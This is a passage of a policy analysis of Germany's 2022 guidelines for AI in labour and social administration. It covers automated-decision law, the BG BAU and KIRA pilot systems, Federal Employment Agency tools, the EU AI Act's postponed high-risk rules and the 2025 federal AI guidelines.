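Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The guidelines describe this as a binding right to have a human make the final decision. This oversimplifies the law, because national law can permit such automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

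Section 31a of Germany's Social Code Book X, in force since 1 January 2017, covers automated decisions in social administration. In the version published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, it allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must still consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would miss. For example, if a woman adds a note that her employer paid two months' wages at once, the authority must consider the note even if its program reads only the income field.

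Other rules in the same book make automated decisions less transparent. The notice may omit the responsible official's name and signature. It may also omit the reasons if the circumstances do not require them, though the recipient can demand them within a year. An authority could comply with these rules and still explain less than the guidelines recommend.

There are two ways to reconcile the values chapter with the footnote. "Final decision" could mean the decision after an objection, so software could decide first and a human would step in only if someone complained. But the same chapter discusses people who make decisions based on AI recommendations, which suggests that a human should decide from the start. Alternatively, the footnote may only grade risk without permitting automated decisions, so that even a harmless decision needs a human. This reading fits the word "always" better. It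 also makes the guidelines stricter than section 31a, because a pension insurer that automatically approved simple claims in full could act lawfully and still break its own commitment.

The Guidelines address such conflicts by treating the matrix as an aid to judgement within the law, not a replacement for it. Its use must comply with Article 22 and section 31a, and its results must not undercut the European AI law, whose draft already classed systems for assessing benefit claims as high-risk. An office therefore cannot use a favourable position on the matrix to escape a legal duty. But this settles only how the matrix relates to the law, and leaves open whether the values chapter allows the pension insurer's automatic approvals.

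## Use, new law and reactions, 2023 to 2026

The Labour Ministry tried out the guidelines in two AI projects it funded, one at an accident insurer and one at the federal pension insurer. Both systems are used to examine employers rather than assess benefit claims, so the projects could not test the guidelines on the decisions that could harm citizens most.

According to Wichman, the ministry chose authorities that had never used AI and projects they could finish within a year, so that an early success would encourage managers and staff to start more. This is a sensible way to begin, but it favours easy cases. Wichman writes that both authorities applied the guidelines consistently. She reports that they involved their staff from the start and trained them, as the guidelines recommend, but she includes no completed checklist or risk assessment and no example of anything the guidelines changed.

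The ministry also brought in outside experts to help authorities apply the guidelines. One result was a set of task sheets that divide the recommendations into tasks for each project role, such as project manager or technical specialist. The sheets include good examples and methods for estimating the work involved. According to Wichman's 2025 article, they were still unpublished but due out soon.

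### Choosing which building firms to visit

BG BAU, the accident insurer for the construction industry, has used its system since December 2023. The software suggests which firms most urgently need a visit from one of about 500 safety inspectors. It looks for patterns in records of accidents, past safety defects, seminar attendance and basic company data.

Before the insurer introduced the software, inspectors who used the available data to judge a firm a risk were right in about 35 per cent of cases. Wichman, who works for the ministry that funded the project, writes that this rate has almost doubled, but she does not say who measured it or on how many firms.

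It is also unclear exactly what the rate measures. The most natural reading is that almost 70 of every 100 firms picked as risky now turn out to be so, compared with 35 before. That would help the inspectors, but they could still be missing many dangerous firms. To find out, the insurer would have to inspect a sample of firms that the software ranked low, which is the kind of check the guidelines describe for pre-sorting.

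The hit rate does not show that the software selects firms fairly either. Inspectors can only record defects at sites they visit, so a firm they have rarely visited may look safer than it is. The guidelines describe the same problem with occupational diseases in the leather industry. Wichman gives no results by size or type of firm, no accident figures from before and after the software was introduced, and no information on whether firms learn why it picked them.

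### KIRA and the audits of employers

The second project is KIRA, an AI system for the auditors of Deutsche Rentenversicherung Bund (DRV Bund), the federal pension insurer. The auditors check whether employers have paid the right social insurance contributions. KIRA is meant to scan the data that employers submit, flag anything unusual, such as a missing record or a strangely low amount, and mark where it is in the documents so that the auditor can check it.

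DRV Bund carries out about 400,000 audits a year with 1,724 staff. That is roughly 230 per person, or less than a day per audit. The plan is to finish audits quickly when KIRA finds nothing unusual and spend the time saved on difficult cases. Its success depends heavily on how much KIRA misses. If KIRA misses unpaid contributions, an auditor told that nothing looks unusual may miss them too, and the employees could lose part of their pension.

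The Bundestag labour committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales* (2025), shows that Deutsche Rentenversicherung Bund (DRV Bund) was still piloting KIRA in November 2025. The committee recommended including a legal basis for the system in a larger bill on social law. Under this provision, DRV Bund would analyse the data before an audit and pass the results to the pension insurer carrying it out, which could be a regional one. DRV Bund's statement on the bill, *Stellungnahme der Deutschen Rentenversicherung Bund* (2025), notes that the bill was meant to put the development and use of AI on a secure legal footing.

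The committee argued that the intrusion was proportionate because the insurers already hold the data, already use simple rule-based programs to find points worth checking, and audit every employer at least once every four years. KIRA would affect what auditors check but not whether an audit takes place, and auditors would still decide how to treat each hint. The committee gave no error rates from the pilot and did not say whether KIRA flags some kinds of employer more often than others without good reason.

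### AI at the Federal Employment Agency

The Federal Employment Agency (BA) now uses far more AI than in 2022, when the drafters could point to its software for enrolment certificates. A list by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2026) of its most important systems, dated 26 January 2026, has about twenty in use and ten more in planning or development. Many are far removed from decisions about citizens, such as a tool that helps programmers write code. The systems closest to benefits read documents:

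- For child benefit, software recognises certificates of training or study. The BA describes this as partial automation of the approval process, or support for the decision.
- In jobcentres, software recognises employment contracts and extracts their contents when someone applies for *Einstiegsgeld*, an allowance for people who leave basic income support for a job.

The list includes several text generators for all BA staff, including one that helps them prepare for counselling sessions, but no system that predicts how long someone will stay unemployed. The network finished its guidelines just before such tools became common. The criticality matrix suits a system with one clear task, but staff may use the same text generator to write a harmless email and the reasons for refusing a benefit. An office would have to assess each use separately.

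The BA does not mention the guidelines in the list or give risk ratings, error rates or results for different groups. The list is only a short overview, so these omissions do not show that the BA ignores the guidelines.

### A job recommender and its ethicist

*Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI* (Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that recommends jobs to unemployed people, which the BA does not yet use. The prototype predicts how likely an employer is to hire the person and how stable and well paid the job would be. The paper is a report by developers on their own project. Three of the five researchers, Mühlbauer, Weber and Ziethmann, work at the BA's research institute, the IAB, which also published the paper. Bauer and Schlögl-Flierl are at the University of Augsburg.

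The team follows "Embedded Ethics and Social Sciences", in which an ethicist works with the developers from the start instead of reviewing the finished product. Experience abroad gave them reason to do so. Poland dropped a system for sorting jobseekers in 2019 after criticism over privacy and inequality, and a Swiss tool never got past the pilot stage because caseworkers doubted its accuracy and refused to use it.

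The researchers first interviewed BA caseworkers from different services, including rehabilitation and career advice, and showed them invented career histories with the prototype's top five job suggestions for each. The caseworkers found the higher-ranked suggestions plausible. They complained that the existing matching software was too rigid because it can rule out suitable people when an employer lists too many requirements. They were open to the new tool but wanted to know where its suggestions came from. They also warned that jobseekers might mistake a suggestion for an order or ignore it.

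These interviews show what caseworkers think of such a tool, but not how they would use it on a busy day. Some interviewees believed that colleagues would be more sceptical. Automation bias would show up only in actual use.

On discrimination, Bauer and colleagues go further than the 2022 guidelines. They warn that removing a trait such as gender can hide discrimination without ending it. They also plan to test the prototype on combinations of traits, such as women over 50 of a particular nationality, because a test of women as a whole could miss a problem that affects only this group. The results are to appear in a later paper, so the study does not yet show whether the prototype is fair.

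Bauer and colleagues base their ethical framework on the EU AI Act and academic work and do not mention the guidelines. This is a little surprising, because the BA belongs to the network and the guidelines cover largely the same topics.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules short of a ban to "high-risk" systems. Wichman expects this class to include some systems in labour and social administration, such as those that help decide whether to grant a benefit. Bauer and colleagues also classify their job recommender as high-risk. It is less certain whether software that only recognises a certificate counts as judging a claim.

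The Act's main duties, set out in Articles 8 to 17, require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, ensure data quality, document how the system works and make it accurate and secure. The system must also keep logs and be designed so that people can supervise it. The guidelines cover most of these subjects too, but they let each authority choose its method of risk assessment, and no outside body enforces them. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency and other authorities will supervise compliance with the Act.

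The duty to keep logs also affects a conflict within the guidelines, which tell authorities to reject any system that could be used to monitor their own staff. An authority that uses a high-risk system will have to keep logs anyway, so it will need rules on who may read them and for what purpose.

Article 86 may matter more for citizens. It gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The drafters saw a gap in data protection law for cases where AI makes a recommendation and a clerk decides, and Article 86 closes much of that gap for these systems.

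However, the main duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days earlier. Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, they will apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is not among the postponed articles, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. A claimant would probably find it hard to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

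According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. For example, people must generally be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, so labelling one is no longer just a recommendation. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but since the Omnibus they only have to take measures to support this. The guidelines are stricter on this point because they make training a condition of human control.

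The network wrote its guidelines partly to cover the period before the European law took effect. The law's rules for systems used to assess benefit claims will now take effect more than five years after the guidelines were published.

### Guidelines for the whole federal administration

In March 2025 the Interior Ministry issued guidelines on AI for all federal authorities. The new digital ministry (BMDS) has since taken over the subject and publishes the text on its website. The BMDS's *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* include a footnote confirming that the 2022 guidelines remain valid for the Labour Ministry and the authorities under it. The two texts differ on several points:

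| | Labour and social administration (2022) | Whole federal administration (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Every algorithmic decision system | AI as defined in the EU AI Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people |
| Human control | A human always makes the final decision | Humans remain responsible, but how closely they supervise depends on the risk. At the least, they can switch the system off |
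| Telling people about AI | Recommended whenever AI helped prepare a decision | Recommended when people deal directly with AI or receive results that nobody has checked |

The difference in the last row matters most to citizens. Suppose AI suggests refusing a course of rehabilitation, and a clerk checks the suggestion, agrees and signs the letter. Under the 2022 guidelines, the authority should tell the applicant that AI was involved, but under the federal guidelines it generally need not, because a human has checked the result. Since the 2022 guidelines remain valid, a pension insurer that signed them should still tell the applicant. An office could easily follow the newer, more convenient rule by mistake.

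The federal guidelines are more useful on text generators. They explain which data staff may enter, warn that such programs invent facts and sources, and come with a two-page handout on writing good instructions. They also ask authorities to list the AI systems they operate in a register, the "Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten" (MaKI). A register shows the public that a system exists, but not whether anyone used it on a particular applicant's case.

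### The revision that has not appeared

The drafters had promised to review the guidelines once the EU AI Act was in place, and it became law in 2024. In her 2025 article, Wichman called the guidelines a "living document" and said adapting them to the Act was an important milestone still to come. No revised version is known.

However, the OECD's database, last updated in December 2025, lists the initiative as non-binding, inactive and complete, with 2023 as its final year. This may only mean that the drafting is over, since guidelines can stay in use after that.

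It is also unclear what happened to the network after Heil left office in May 2025 and Bärbel Bas took over the ministry. Wichman writes that the members still meet regularly, but she last checked her article's web links in December 2024, so her description probably dates from Heil's time.

### Reactions

No union, welfare association, claimants' group or digital rights organisation is known to have published a response to the guidelines themselves. The known reactions come from governments and international bodies, and consist of little more than the footnote in the federal guidelines and the OECD's entry.

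The bill that would give KIRA a legal basis would also allow social authorities to develop AI with personal data they had collected for other purposes. They could do this only if anonymous data would distort the results and the system served one of their own legal tasks. They would have to replace names and similar details with codes, restrict access and set a date for deletion. They could also obtain data from other social authorities if the data were relevant to their own work. The 2022 guidelines say that personal data should, as a rule, be used only for their original purpose, so the bill would turn a possible exception into a general permission.

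The left-wing party Die Linke tried to remove this permission. It objected that the clause was too general and did not rule out harmful uses, such as a form of predictive policing in the welfare system. It also opposed any use of such data without the informed consent of the people concerned. The committee voted the proposal down. In its report, it argued that training a system does not usually produce decisions or findings about individuals, and that the later use of the system is a separate legal question.

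This is a fair answer to the worry about the training itself, but a weaker one to the worry about how the system is used afterwards. A study of AI in social insurance by the DIA (2024), a German institute for retirement provision, describes how authorities can compare their records with other data and use the result to check entitlement automatically, stop benefits or impose sanctions. An authority would still need a legal basis to use a system in this way, but the bill would make such a system easier to build.

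In the summer of 2026, the right-wing AfD asked the government what criteria federal authorities use to decide where to use AI, and warned that ministries might apply different standards. The digital ministry replied on 27 August. Its reply, in the Bundesregierung's *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), lists the AI Act, data protection law, budget law and the federal guidelines, but not the Labour Ministry's 2022 guidelines. The questions concerned the federal administration as a whole, so the omission does not mean that the Labour Ministry has dropped them.

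The government replied that the law already guarantees a uniform standard. This is hard to reconcile with its own guidelines, because the 2022 and 2025 texts differ on when to tell citizens about AI, and the law does not settle every such case.

The AfD also asked how the government would stop officials from approving AI output without checking it. The government answered that it follows Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. But Article 14 is one of the postponed rules and will not bind benefit systems until December 2027, though authorities can follow it voluntarily before then. The 2022 guidelines contain more practical advice on this question.
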